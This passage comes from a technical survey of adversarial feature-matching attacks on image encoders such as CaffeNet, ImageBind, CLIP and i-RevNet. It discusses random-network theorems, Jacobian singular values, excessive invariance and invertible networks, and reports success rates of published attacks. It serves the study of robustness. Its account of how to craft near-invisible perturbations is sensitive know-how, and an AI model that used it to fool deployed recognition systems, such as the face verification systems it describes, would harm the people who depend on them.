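These estimates are close to the results for ordinary random weights. Some of the agreement is luck, since 80 is a round number and CaffeNet isn't linear even with random weights. The estimate also predicts a perfect copy at FC7 for any cap above 13 levels, but the measured ratio at a cap of 15 was 0.13. Still, the pattern suggests that copying in a random network works in large part because the network has far fewer features than pixel values, which is a basic fact about its structure.

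It does not explain the trained network nearly as well. Training brought the ratio at Conv2 down to 0.66, well below the estimate, and made it the same as at Norm2, which has less than a quarter as many features. Sabour and colleagues also noticed that the third convolutional layer was easier to copy than Norm2, despite having more features, and they concluded that the relation between the number of features and the quality of the copy is not straightforward. (They describe both Conv2 and Norm2 as having more features than the image has values, but by their own count this is true only of Conv2.)

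Copying in a random network shows that structure can be enough when the weights are random. It doesn't show that structure is the reason for copying in a trained network, because training could have removed the original weakness and introduced another. A given structure also doesn't make copying inevitable. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) says that after robust training, which uses worst-case small changes to each image, images with similar features tend to look alike.

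### Theorems about random networks

Since 2020, mathematicians have proved a related result about random networks with a single output, whose sign serves as the label. They showed that a small change to the input can flip the label. Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved this in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to a wide range of layer sizes in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*.

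Their theorem fixes an image and the number of layers, and then draws the weights at random. With probability at least 1 − p, one step along the gradient flips the sign of the output, and the size of the step satisfies

length of the change / length of the image ≤ c · √(log(1/p) / n)

where n is the number of input values and c depends only on the number of layers.

The reason is easiest to see in a linear network, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. When the number of input values, n, is large, a random list of weights w is almost at right angles to any given image x, so the output w·x is only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√n. Moving the image by about ‖x‖/√n in the direction of w, or in the opposite direction, cancels the output, and a slightly longer move reverses its sign. For an image of CaffeNet's size, √n is about 393, so the change is about 0.25% of the image's length.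 Bartlett and colleagues prove that random networks are close enough to linear near the image for the same argument to work.

Their proof needs layers far wider than any real network has. The narrowest layer's width must exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, and the exponent is 240 times the number of hidden layers. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed this requirement and allowed many non-linear rules besides replacing negatives with zero. Their result holds in the limit where the image size and layer widths grow without bound. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, covered convolutional networks, though his proof shows that a suitable change exists without giving a method for finding it.

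De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, proved a matching lower bound on the change needed to flip the sign of a very wide random network's output. Apart from logarithmic factors, changes much smaller than 1/√n of the image's length are unlikely to flip it. They also proved that moving an image by a fair fraction of its length in a direction chosen in advance usually leaves the label unchanged, which fits the weak effect of random noise on trained classifiers.

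These results don't prove that features can be copied, which is much harder than flipping the sign of the output. The proofs suggest that changes this small don't copy features. Montanari and Wu show that the features in the hidden layers hardly change, relative to their size, when the output changes sign. Bartlett and colleagues set a limit on how far the hidden features can move for any image in a small neighbourhood of the original. The output is the sum of a great many terms that nearly cancel, so a slight shift in each can change its sign. An image that fools the network in this way keeps almost exactly its original features, which remain very different from those of an unrelated photograph.

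This does not contradict the experiments on CaffeNet, where a cap of 10 levels allowed changes dozens of times as long as those in the theorems. When changes that long are allowed, the random-weight test is better evidence about copying than the theorems.

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) identifies components of modern networks that can produce any output, given the right input, for almost all settings of their weights. That input could be anywhere, and may be the target photograph itself, so the result leaves open whether another such input lies close to the source.

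Structure can also work against fragility. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random network with an enormous number of layers, at least the cube of the number of input values, probably gives nearly the same output for every image of the same length. No small change can then flip the sign. This happens because each random layer brings the features of different images closer together. If θ is the angle between two feature vectors before a wide layer, the angle θ′ after it satisfies, on average,

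cos θ′ = (sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ

By this formula, two inputs at right angles are about 71 degrees apart after one layer and 36 degrees apart after seven, which is how many layers with weights CaffeNet has up to FC7. An angle of 5 degrees shrinks only to about 4.7 over the same seven layers. Differences between unrelated images therefore shrink much faster than slight ones, so a small change to an image covers a larger share of the distance to an unrelated image. CaffeNet's layers are more complicated than the formula assumes, but a low distance ratio may well be easier to achieve in a random network than in a trained one.

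Some of the fragility in these theorems can survive training. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) proves that a single gradient step still finds a small harmful change to the input of two-layer networks whose weights stay near their random starting values throughout training. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) describes how the fragility could survive even if the weights move far from those values. If the training images vary only in certain directions, training never adjusts the weights in the other directions, and an attacker can exploit the random starting values that remain there. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights during training, reduce this weakness, so even in this simple case the fragility depends on training choices as well as on structure.

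Experiments on trained networks have had mixed results. De Palma and colleagues measured the smallest change to an image that flips its label, before and after training. Training barely affected the size of this change on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but reduced it by a factor of about three on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

### Where copying failed

Sabour and colleagues also report failures, which help separate the effects of network structure from those of training. With LeNet, a small early network, they could copy features for some images from MNIST and CIFAR10. For others, they had to raise the cap on pixel changes so far that traces of the target became visible in the altered image.

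Image size may be part of the reason. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values and a CIFAR10 photograph has 3,072, compared with 154,587 for a CaffeNet image, so the smaller images allow far fewer small changes to add together. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, before training, the vulnerability of common networks grows with the square root of the number of input values. By that rule, an image of CaffeNet's size would be about 14 times as vulnerable as a digit and 7 times as vulnerable as a CIFAR10 photograph. The theorem is about the network's training objective, not its features, but the failures would be expected if something similar held for copying. Sabour and colleagues mention other possible factors, including the depth of the network and how much of the image each unit responds to.

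A failure with CaffeNet itself is harder to explain by structure alone. The version trained on ILSVRC was fine-tuned, or trained further, on Flickr Style, a set of photographs labelled by visual style. The search could still easily match a target's class scores, but at FC7 it often stopped without getting close. The layers up to FC7 had the same structure as before, and copying had worked there both with the original trained weights and with random ones.

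They suggest that fine-tuning had distorted the features to suit the new task, so minimising distance at FC7 was no longer useful. Good copies may also have existed that the optimiser failed to find. Either way, the weights affected whether this search succeeded.

Training a network on a narrow subject doesn't by itself prevent copying. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016), a follow-up on face recognition, showed this with VGG Face, a network trained only on photographs of 2,622 people. Many face recognition systems store an average of the features from several photographs of each person, and accept a new photograph if its features are close enough to that average. The LOTS method adjusts an image until its features are close enough, changing each pixel value by at most one level per step and stopping after 500 steps if it hasn't succeeded.

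Rozsa and colleagues altered photographs of 12 people, six of whom were not in the training data, to impersonate every other person in the set. They set the system's threshold so that it would wrongly accept one unaltered stranger in a thousand. Every attempt succeeded, and most of the changes in the examples they show are imperceptible. When they attacked the complete classifier, whether through its features or its final output, they failed for between 41 and 45 people out of more than 2,600, and largely the same people each time. People with distinctive faces needed larger changes to pass as someone else, but whether the network had trained on their faces made no clear difference.

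The goal was easier than in the CaffeNet experiments, because the features only had to come within a set distance of an average and the search could stop once they did. Still, a network specialised in faces was highly vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. The trouble with Flickr Style therefore probably came from how fine-tuning changed those particular features, or from the optimiser, and not simply from the narrowness of the new task.

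## The view that features are orderly but very sensitive in some directions

Both the number of features and the trained weights affect how easily one image can copy another. According to a geometric account that combines the two, an extractor behaves almost like a fixed matrix close to any photograph. This matrix stretches changes in a few directions enormously and barely stretches changes in most others. An image has far more pixel values than features, so some change to the pixels will almost always produce the target features. That change can be small if it is mainly in the directions that the matrix stretches most.

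### Small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the simplest version of this account. It starts with a single linear feature, a weighted sum of n pixel values. If each value can change by at most ε, the feature rises most when every value with a positive weight increases by ε and every value with a negative weight decreases by ε. If the weights have average size m, the feature rises by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixel values even though ε stays the same.

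A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A cap of 10 levels out of 255 is about 0.039 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and if every value moves that far, the Euclidean length of the change is

(10/255) × √150,528 ≈ 15.2

If every weight has size 0.001, a change that follows the signs of the weights moves the feature by 0.039 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 5.9. A change with random signs typically moves it by only 0.001 × 15.2, or about 0.015, because most of the contributions cancel. Although both changes alter every pixel value by the same amount, the aligned one moves the feature √150,528, or about 388, times as far, which is why random noise is a poor substitute for an optimised change.

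Goodfellow and colleagues thought real networks were linear enough for the same trick to work. They computed the gradient of a classifier's loss once and moved every pixel value up or down by ε, according to the gradient's sign. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the brightness range, this single step produced error rates of 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a non-linear network. They also followed one digit along such a direction and found that the class scores changed in nearly straight segments and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range. At least along that line, this contradicts Szegedy and colleagues' conjecture that misclassified images are scattered like the rational numbers among the reals.

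Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the formal argument unconvincing. They showed that linear classifiers do not always have this weakness, and that when they do, the images that fool them differ from those that fool deep networks. A shift of 5.9 also may not be unusually large if the feature's normal range grows with the number of pixels, as the shift does.

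Copying faces another difficulty, which Goodfellow and colleagues mention in passing. One change usually cannot line up with the weights of every class at once, and copying 1,024 features is a much harder case of the same problem.

### The price of an arbitrary target

Let v be the wanted shift in the features, f(t) − f(x), and suppose the extractor is linear near the source image, with Jacobian J. A perfect copy then needs a change d to the image for which Jd = v. This gives 1,024 equations, one per feature, in 150,528 unknowns, one per pixel value. If the rows of J are linearly independent, there are infinitely many solutions, which form a flat space of 149,504 dimensions. This dimension argument guarantees that a solution exists, but not that any solution is small.

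To find the shortest solution, note that any part of d that J maps to zero adds length without moving the features, so the shortest solution has no such part. What remains has the form Jᵀa, where a contains one number per feature. Substituting this into Jd = v gives JJᵀa = v, and therefore

d = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹v

The singular values determine its length. J pairs a set of directions in the image, all at right angles to each other, with a set of directions uᵢ in feature space, also at right angles. Moving the image by a length of 1 along the i-th image direction moves the features by sᵢ along uᵢ. The wanted shift has a component uᵢ·v along uᵢ, so producing it takes a change of length |uᵢ·v|/sᵢ, and by Pythagoras the total is

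‖d‖ = √( Σ (uᵢ·v)² / sᵢ² )

Take three features with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1, let each uᵢ correspond to one feature, and let v = (1, 1, 1). The shortest change has length

√(1/100 + 1/1 + 1/0.01) = √101.01 ≈ 10.05

| Directions matched | Length of change | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Strongest two | 1.005 | 0.58 |
| All three | 10.05 | 0 |

The weakest direction accounts for 99% of the squared length, so it largely determines how much the image must change for a full copy. Spread over 150,528 pixel values, a length of 10.05 is a typical change of 6.6 levels out of 255. Leaving the weakest direction unmatched reduces this to 0.7 levels, but more than half of the original feature distance remains.

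Uneven sensitivity therefore makes it harder, not easier, to copy an arbitrary target. If all three singular values were 5.8, which gives the same sum of squares, the copy would need a change of length only 0.30. Strong directions explain why certain large shifts are cheap, such as crossing the border to another label, where the attacker can use whichever direction costs least. They explain the copying of arbitrary photographs only if the differences between photographs lie mostly along strong directions, or if even the weak directions are strong enough. (The formula is for Euclidean length. Under a cap on each pixel value, the best change is a different one.)

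In practice, people also don't use the formula to make matched images. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, explain that repeatedly inverting the Jacobian is unstable, and that gradient attacks are closely related to a method from robotics that uses the transpose, Jᵀ, instead. In a linear extractor, each step of a gradient search shrinks the error along uᵢ by a fraction proportional to sᵢ². In the example, if the step size is set to remove the error along the strongest direction in one step, halving the error takes about 70 steps along the middle direction and about 7,000 along the weakest. A short search will therefore copy the target along the strong directions and leave the rest of the difference largely unchanged.

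### Copying in ImageBind

Shaeke Salman, Md Montasir Bin Shams and Xiuwen Liu studied this geometry in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*. They worked mainly with ImageBind, which places images, text and other kinds of data in one feature space. Its image encoder has 630 million weights and outputs 1,024 features.

Their matching procedure is plain gradient descent on the squared feature distance, with no cap on the pixels and no penalty for larger changes. It took about 25,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and about 3,000 at 0.09. In the run they plot, the features steadily approach the target's while the average pixel difference grows but stays very small.

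Salman and colleagues also computed the full Jacobian, a 1,024 by 150,528 matrix, at one of their photographs. A few of its singular values are much larger than the rest. To check these values, they moved the photograph along each corresponding direction and measured how fast the features changed. The measured rates matched the singular values well.

They then compared three kinds of direction: those found by the matching search, random ones, and random ones within the null space, the set of changes that should not affect the features at all according to the Jacobian. The features changed about 100 times as fast along the directions found by the search as along random ones, and about 10,000 times as fast as along those in the null space.

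Having more pixels than features explains only part of the factor of 100. If all 1,024 singular values were equal, the features would respond to the best direction only about 12 times as strongly as to a random one (√(150,528/1,024) ≈ 12). The rest of the gap must come from uneven singular values.

The paper is weak evidence about how often copying works, because it consists almost entirely of examples. They come from three large photograph collections and cover ImageBind, several versions of CLIP and five other families of vision transformer. ImageBind classified altered pictures of cats as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. Salman and colleagues report the same findings on every image they used, and say they picked many of the examples at random and discarded none. But they give no number of attempts, success rate or average distance ratio, and they show the singular values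 for only a few images. Zhang and colleagues did count their attempts, and most failed under tight caps.

### Straight paths and a failed linear test

Salman and colleagues also blended a source image gradually into its matched image and recorded how similar the features were to those of the two original images. The similarity changed at a roughly constant rate. Roth and colleagues found that in classifiers, too, the features typically moved towards the new class at a nearly constant rate along the line from an image to a version that changes its label.

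This seems to contradict the linear test on CaffeNet, in which Sabour and colleagues never got closer than 80% of the original distance from the target. But the two results come from different networks and measure different things. The linear test chose the change using only the slope at the source image. The straight paths lead to a change that a full search had already found by recalculating the slope at every step. Features can vary quite smoothly along a line to a known solution even if the slope at the starting point doesn't indicate where that solution is.

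The plots also reduce 1,024 features to a single measure of similarity, which can rise steadily while individual features speed up, slow down or turn back. If every feature changed at a constant rate along the path, the Jacobian at the source would predict the end point exactly. But Salman and colleagues found notable differences between the singular values at an original image and those at its altered version, which suggests that the Jacobian changes along the way.

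*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear account by computing exactly where a network switches between linear pieces along a line. Ordinary images and their adversarial versions lay on different pieces, and the network switched significantly more often in the adversarial direction than in random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear account. That conclusion is too strong, because a line made of a thousand short segments can still be nearly straight if the slope hardly changes from one to the next. A more useful test would measure how far an image can be moved before the prediction from its Jacobian goes wrong.

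### How far the slope can be trusted

Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured this distance for seven trained encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, on 1,000 photographs. They moved each photograph in a fixed direction by increasing amounts and compared the actual and predicted shifts in its features. They counted the prediction as failed once the squared length of the shift was off by more than about 10% or the cosine between the actual and predicted shifts fell below 0.9. Distances are given as the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value, in grey levels out of 255.

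In random directions, the median distance at which the prediction failed ranged from 0.05 levels for CLIP to 0.31 for DINOv2. For every encoder except DINOv2, that median is smaller than the rounding error in an ordinary 8-bit image, which is about 0.29 levels. In the most sensitive direction, the prediction failed at much smaller distances. For four of the seven encoders, the median was at or below the smallest change tested, 0.0066 levels.

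In random directions, the features first moved further than predicted, up to 2.8 times as far for CLIP, and then fell short of the prediction at changes of between 4 and 20 levels. In the most sensitive direction, they fell short from the start. A change of 1.17 levels shifted them by between 2% and 18% of the predicted length, depending on the encoder.

A search that relies on the slope at the source should therefore fail, as in the 2015 test, because it depends on large predicted shifts in the strongest directions, and most of each shift will not occur. CaffeNet was not among the seven encoders, but three of them were, like CaffeNet, classifiers trained on labelled photographs.

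The same measurements also count against the linear account as a literal description of copying. Strict caps in copying experiments range from about 2 to 16 grey levels, well beyond the range in which the Jacobian at the source image is accurate. The null space is not flat over that range either. In most images, changes of around one grey level that should have had no effect according to the Jacobian moved the features as much as the Jacobian predicts for a random direction. The very low sensitivities that Salman and colleagues reported in the null space must therefore apply only very close to an image.

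These departures from linearity may make copying easier. In ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, the 1,024th singular value was effectively zero for 836 of the 1,000 photographs, so the formula for the shortest change implies that an exact copy would need an impractically large one. But the features respond more than predicted in the weak directions, though less than predicted in the strongest ones. In the 164 photographs where Szymkowiak and colleagues could measure the response at rank 1,024, the median response peaked at more than eight times its predicted length. If the features become more sensitive in weak directions a short distance from the photograph, a copy could need a much smaller change than the formula suggests.

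Training also reduced the range over which the linear prediction held. With random weights, the prediction held up to a median of 13.2 levels in the encoder ConvNeXt-T and 6.9 in ViT-S/16, but training brought both below 0.2. ResNet-50 started at only 0.26 levels and ended at 0.15. This may help explain why an estimate based on a random linear map suited CaffeNet better before training than after.

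The slope remains useful beyond the range in which it is accurate. Szymkowiak and colleagues examined ODIN, a method that makes one small change to an image to help detect unfamiliar inputs. After this change, the classifier's confidence had typically moved by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount, but it had moved in the predicted direction in at least 97.8% of images. They found similar results with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters a label by repeatedly treating the classifier as linear. Its first step, typically of 0.06 to 0.13 levels, altered the label in at most 39.4% of images, though the median change in the scores was 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. A few more steps were usually enough to alter the label.

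So the slope indicates direction well but distance poorly. That is enough for feature matching, which takes many small steps. It is also consistent with the straight paths, since a movement 10% or 30% off its predicted size could still look roughly straight on a plot.

But the features are not smooth at the scale of these searches. Szymkowiak and colleagues also tracked the direction in which the features moved as an image changed steadily in a random direction. In the four encoders they tested, the features were moving almost at right angles to their starting direction once the image had changed by between 1 and 2.7 levels. These extractors are orderly in the sense that their slopes can guide a search, which is a much weaker property than being linear near a photograph.

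### Where current encoders are most sensitive

All seven encoders are much more sensitive in some directions than in others. According to the Jacobian, a small step in the most sensitive direction moves the features about 130 to 220 times as far as a step of the same size in a random direction. If the Jacobian's singular values were all equal, the ratio would be between 9 and 20, depending on the number of features.

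Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, compared 26 encoders using an effective rank, which expresses how evenly an encoder spreads its sensitivity:

effective rank = (Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ²

Three equal singular values give a rank of 3, while the values 10, 1 and 0.1 from the example above give 1.2. Chung and Kim estimated the leading singular values from a limited number of random probes, so their figures are better for comparing encoders than for counting sensitive directions. On random-noise images, the average rank was 30.9 with random weights and 18.4 after training, and the rank fell in all 26 encoders. The singular values drop quickly after the first few in CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. They are much more even in Barlow Twins, whose training penalises features for duplicating one another.

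The formula for the size of nudge needed implies that an encoder like Barlow Twins should be easier to push towards an arbitrary target than one like CLIP, if their total sensitivity is the same. Chung and Kim studied whether an encoder's features show which shape is in which position, and found that encoders with a higher effective rank tend to do better. They did not test how easily the features can be pushed towards a target.

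*JLD* (2026), which proposes a measure of how different two images look, describes a similar concentration inside an encoder. It computes how strongly the encoder's output responds to changes in the features of its first block. Just 64 directions account for 76.5% of the total squared sensitivity, and the method uses the same 64 for every image and every position within it. This suggests that part of the pattern comes from the encoder rather than from individual photographs, though the result concerns early features, and pixels might behave differently.

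The geometric account of copying depends on whether photographs differ from one another mainly along the sensitive directions. Asperti (2026) provides some indirect evidence in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*. He collected the CLIP features of paintings by people and by image generators and computed their principal components, the directions in which the features vary most across the collection. The two groups separate along these directions without any training to tell them apart.

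Asperti then searched for small changes that would move a painting along the first principal component. He limited how much each pixel value could change and penalised differences between neighbouring pixels to discourage grainy noise. In four examples with maximum changes of 11 to 12.5 levels, the paintings moved between 0.21 and 0.47 in the plane of the first two components and still looked almost the same. A barely visible change can therefore move an image along at least one direction in which real images differ strongly.

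CLIP's feature vectors have length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. The largest of the four movements is about as long as the shift from removing all colour from a painting. Grey versions of the paintings have an average cosine similarity of about 0.90 to the originals, which corresponds to a distance of roughly 0.45. However, removing colour hardly disturbs the separation between the two groups, because little of the resulting shift lies along the components that separate them.

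The four examples may also be unusually good. In a later round, Asperti confined the changes mostly to edges and textured areas and added a penalty on fine detail. The average movement along the first component was then only 0.079 for the AI-generated paintings in one collection. His search also adjusted only that component, leaving the rest of CLIP's 768 features free instead of matching them to a target, so it avoided the weak directions that make a full copy difficult.

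## The view that features ignore too much of the image

The claim about chaos and the geometric account both focus on how far the source image's features move after a small change. Another view focuses on how closely the altered image's features match the target's. If an altered photograph of food has nearly the same features as a photograph of a herd of zebra, the extractor has lost, or almost lost, most of what people use to tell the two pictures apart. On this view, the main fault of learned features is too much invariance.

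Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, give the idea a precise form. For any image t, they consider all the images that the extractor cannot distinguish from it:

S(t) = { x* : f(x*) = f(t) }

The shared-feature set of t contains all the images with the same features as t. It can be defined at any layer, including the class scores, or more loosely as all the images that get the same label as t. Images with equal features get equal scores, and images with equal scores get the same label, so the feature set lies inside the score set, which lies inside the label set. The label set is too loose to be very useful. As Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, a picture of an 8 shares its label with every other digit that the network mistakes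 for an 8.

A large set of images that share the same features is a fault only if the extractor should tell some of them apart. The earlier estimate for random linear maps also suggests that features are easier to copy when the extractor discards most of the image, so they should be much harder to copy if it discards nothing.

### Two descriptions of one error

Jacobsen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. In a perturbation-based example, which Tramèr and colleagues call sensitivity-based, the network's label changes but people still see the original class. In an invariance-based example, people see a different class but the network's output stays the same. Let D be the network's label, o the label a person would give, and x* the altered image:

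measured from x₁: D(x*) ≠ D(x₁), but o(x*) = o(x₁)

measured from x₂: D(x*) = D(x₂), but o(x*) ≠ o(x₂)

The same image can show that a network is both too sensitive and too invariant. Suppose a network treats an altered food photograph as a photograph of zebras. If we compare the altered photograph with the original, the network is too sensitive, because a change that people hardly care about altered its output. If we compare it with the zebra photograph instead, the network is too invariant, because its output is the same even though the zebras are gone. Jacobsen and colleagues call this change of reference the key difference between the two kinds of failure.

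A matched image alone is therefore not evidence for one account over the other. Telling them apart requires comparing extractors that discard different amounts of information from the image.

A network can also ignore something important and still make no mistakes on ordinary data. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with points on two spheres, one inside the other, where the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. If the points have 100 coordinates and the radii are 1 and 10, a rule might compute each point's distance from the centre using only the first 99 coordinates, and call the point outer if the result is above 5.5. On the outer sphere a single coordinate is typically about 1, so leaving one out lowers the distance from 10 to about 9.95, and the rule gets practically every random point right. But raising the ignored coordinate of an inner point to about 9.95 moves it to the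 outer sphere without changing the rule's answer.

They trained a network on 500,000 such points. It classified all of them and 100,000 new ones correctly, but they could still move inner points to the outer sphere without changing its predictions. Testing on more random points would probably not have revealed the problem.

### Swapping the discarded variables

In most networks it is hard to find out what the class scores leave out. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a network that they could run backwards. Most of its blocks split their input into two halves, a and b, and compute

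a′ = b and b′ = a + g(b)

where g is an ordinary stack of layers. To undo the step, set b = a′ and then a = b′ − g(a′). This works even if g loses information, because b itself passes through unchanged.

The final output has as many numbers as the image. In the version trained on ILSVRC, 1,000 of them serve directly as class scores, and the rest have no effect on the classification. This version had an error rate of 29.5%, between those of two standard classifiers, VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%).

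Because the network is invertible, it can turn any mixture of outputs back into an image. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the scores of image A with the discarded variables of image B:

x* = f⁻¹(scores of A, discarded variables of B)

The resulting pictures look like B, sometimes with coloured artefacts, but all 1,000 of their class scores are exactly those of A. If we treat the scores as features, each picture copies A's features perfectly, and no search was needed to make it. Jacobsen and colleagues also matched class scores in ResNet-152, which is not invertible, using 3,000 steps of ordinary gradient search with no limit on how much the image could change. The match was only approximate, but they saw the same failure.

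This is strong evidence that class scores leave out most of what people see. It is weaker evidence about feature matching in general, because Jacobsen and colleagues show examples without giving a success rate or a measured distance from B. Class scores are also the most condensed output of a classifier, and captioners and language models usually use richer features from an earlier layer.

"Discarded" is also a slightly misleading word. On MNIST, the discarded variables still contained plenty of information about the digit that the network's scores did not use. A new classifier that used only those variables had an error rate of 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the network's own scores.

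### A loss that penalises unused information

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability. In terms of information,

I(label; image) = I(label; scores) + I(label; discarded variables, given the scores)

Cross-entropy rewards an increase in the first term. Once the scores predict the training labels, the second term is close to zero, even if the discarded variables also contain the same information. The network can then rely on a few convenient clues and leave the rest unused.

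Their alternative adds a second classifier, which tries to read the label from the discarded variables while the main network tries to make it fail:

minimise over the network, maximise over the second classifier: −log p(correct label from scores) + log p(correct label from discarded variables)

They add another term to keep training stable and the two groups of variables independent. They also prove that if the discarded variables contain no information about the label, the scores keep all of that information when the data change. The theorem assumes that the change does not make the discarded variables more informative about the label, and that no information about the label is available only by combining them with the scores.

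On MNIST, the new loss left the error rate almost unchanged at 0.38%, and swapping the discarded variables now changed a digit's style but not its identity. The second classifier's error rose from 0.34% to 27.7%, which is a large improvement. But guessing among ten digits would give an error of about 90%, so the theorem's condition did not hold in practice.

Jacobsen and colleagues then planted a shortcut in the training digits, a single pixel whose position revealed the class, and removed it for the test. The invertible network's error rate was 57.1% with ordinary training and 34.7% with the new loss. When the shortcut was a background texture, the error rates were 73.7% and 60.0%. The new loss reduced error in both experiments, but both used digits, and they do not show the same gains on photographs.

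### An extractor that loses nothing

If copying is possible because the extractor loses information, an invertible extractor should prevent it. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) describes such a network. Its fully one-to-one version turns the 150,528 values of an image into 3,072 channels of 7 by 7 numbers, also 150,528 in total. No two images have the same features at this layer. The network's error rate on ILSVRC is 26.7%, against 24.7% for ResNet-50, so an extractor does not need to lose information to classify well.

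Chaturvedi and Garain ran One Image Many Outputs, their attack that starts from a single fixed photograph, on i-RevNet. The targets were 100 correctly classified photographs from 41 classes, and the source photograph came from a different class. This time they capped the change to each pixel value. The attack succeeded for 86% of the targets at a cap of 2 levels, 99% at 5 and 100% at 10. They concluded that i-RevNet gives similar features to dissimilar images, and that invertibility is not enough to protect a system.

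The i-RevNet result is the strongest evidence against the simple version of the invariance view. In i-RevNet, no two images have exactly the same features, so the attack cannot have worked by finding another image that shares the target's features. A weaker version of the view may still be right if dissimilar images can have very similar but unequal features.

### Unstable inverses

An extractor for two-pixel images could map (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0.001 · x₂). No two different images would get the same features, but two images that differ only in their second pixels, by 200 levels, would have features only 0.2 apart. The inverse has to multiply the second feature by 1,000, so a slight error in that feature becomes a large error in the image.

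Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, describe the problem with a pair of limits:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ and ‖x − y‖ ≤ L* · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖

L limits how steep the extractor can be, and L* limits how steep its inverse can be. If L* is small, very different images cannot have nearly equal features. When a small change to the source produces a matched image whose features nearly equal the target's, the extractor must be steep between the source and the matched image, and the inverse must be steep between the matched image and the target.

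*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) shows how insensitivity and extreme sensitivity are connected in a one-to-one linear map. If the map's largest singular value is many times its smallest, scaling the map so that the largest is near 1 makes it almost insensitive to changes in some directions, while scaling it so that the smallest is near 1 makes it extremely sensitive to changes in others.

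Behrmann and colleagues measured these singular values in invertible classifiers for CIFAR10's small colour photographs. One common type of block multiplies half of its numbers by factors that can be close to zero. A factor of 0.1 in each of ten blocks would shrink a difference by a factor of ten billion. In a network of such blocks, the smallest singular value was 1.9 × 10⁻¹², and the computer could no longer invert the network. In a network whose blocks only add, as i-RevNet's do, the singular values ranged from 0.061 to 4,400.

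Ordinary classification training does nothing to prevent such instability, but a penalty on steepness in both directions reduced it with almost no effect on accuracy. The penalty narrowed the range to between 0.096 and 15 in the first network and between 0.087 and 26 in the second. Behrmann and colleagues did not try feature matching on the more stable networks, though doing so would be an informative test of the weaker view.

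For i-RevNet, Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon computed the singular values at a typical photograph. The 1,000 strongest of the 150,528 directions account for 80% of the total squared sensitivity, and the 10,000 strongest for 97%. To see what this could mean for copying, suppose that the network were linear and that source and target differed by 80 levels, spread evenly over all directions. Matching the 1,000 strongest directions would take a typical change of

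√(1,000 / 150,528) × 80 ≈ 6.5 levels

and would leave a distance ratio of √0.2, or about 0.45. Matching the 10,000 strongest would take about 21 levels and leave a ratio of 0.17. A fairly small change could therefore produce a partial copy even though the extractor loses nothing. This is only a rough guide, because real photographs do not differ evenly in all directions and linear predictions fail over much shorter distances in the encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured.

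The inverse of i-RevNet is not wildly unstable, either. When Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon ran photographs through the network and back, the relative error averaged 3 × 10⁻⁶, close to the computer's rounding error.

### Equal labels without equal features

Chaturvedi and Garain do not report how close the altered images came to their targets in i-RevNet's feature space. As in their other experiments, they compared only the outputs, which here are labels.

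The label is a poor substitute, because i-RevNet loses information after its invertible part. It averages each of the 3,072 channels over its 49 positions, replaces negative averages with zero and computes the class scores from the result. Describing how each channel varies around its average takes another 147,456 numbers, and none of that variation affects the label. Even the averages contain more information than classification requires, since Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon could reduce them to about 200 principal components on a 100-class task before accuracy fell noticeably.

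A matched image could therefore get the target's label while most of its features remained far from the target's. The search tried to match all the features, so they probably moved some way toward the target's. But the cap of 2 levels is less than a third of the 6.5 levels in the rough estimate above, and even 6.5 levels would leave almost half of the distance between the features. The search still succeeded for 86 of 100 targets at that cap, which suggests that an image can get the target's label when its features are far from a close copy.

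The experiment shows that invertible features don't protect a classifier from this attack, at least for the one source photograph used. The distance ratios would show whether i-RevNet places unlike photographs close together, which is a separate question.

### Long arms of unchanged confidence

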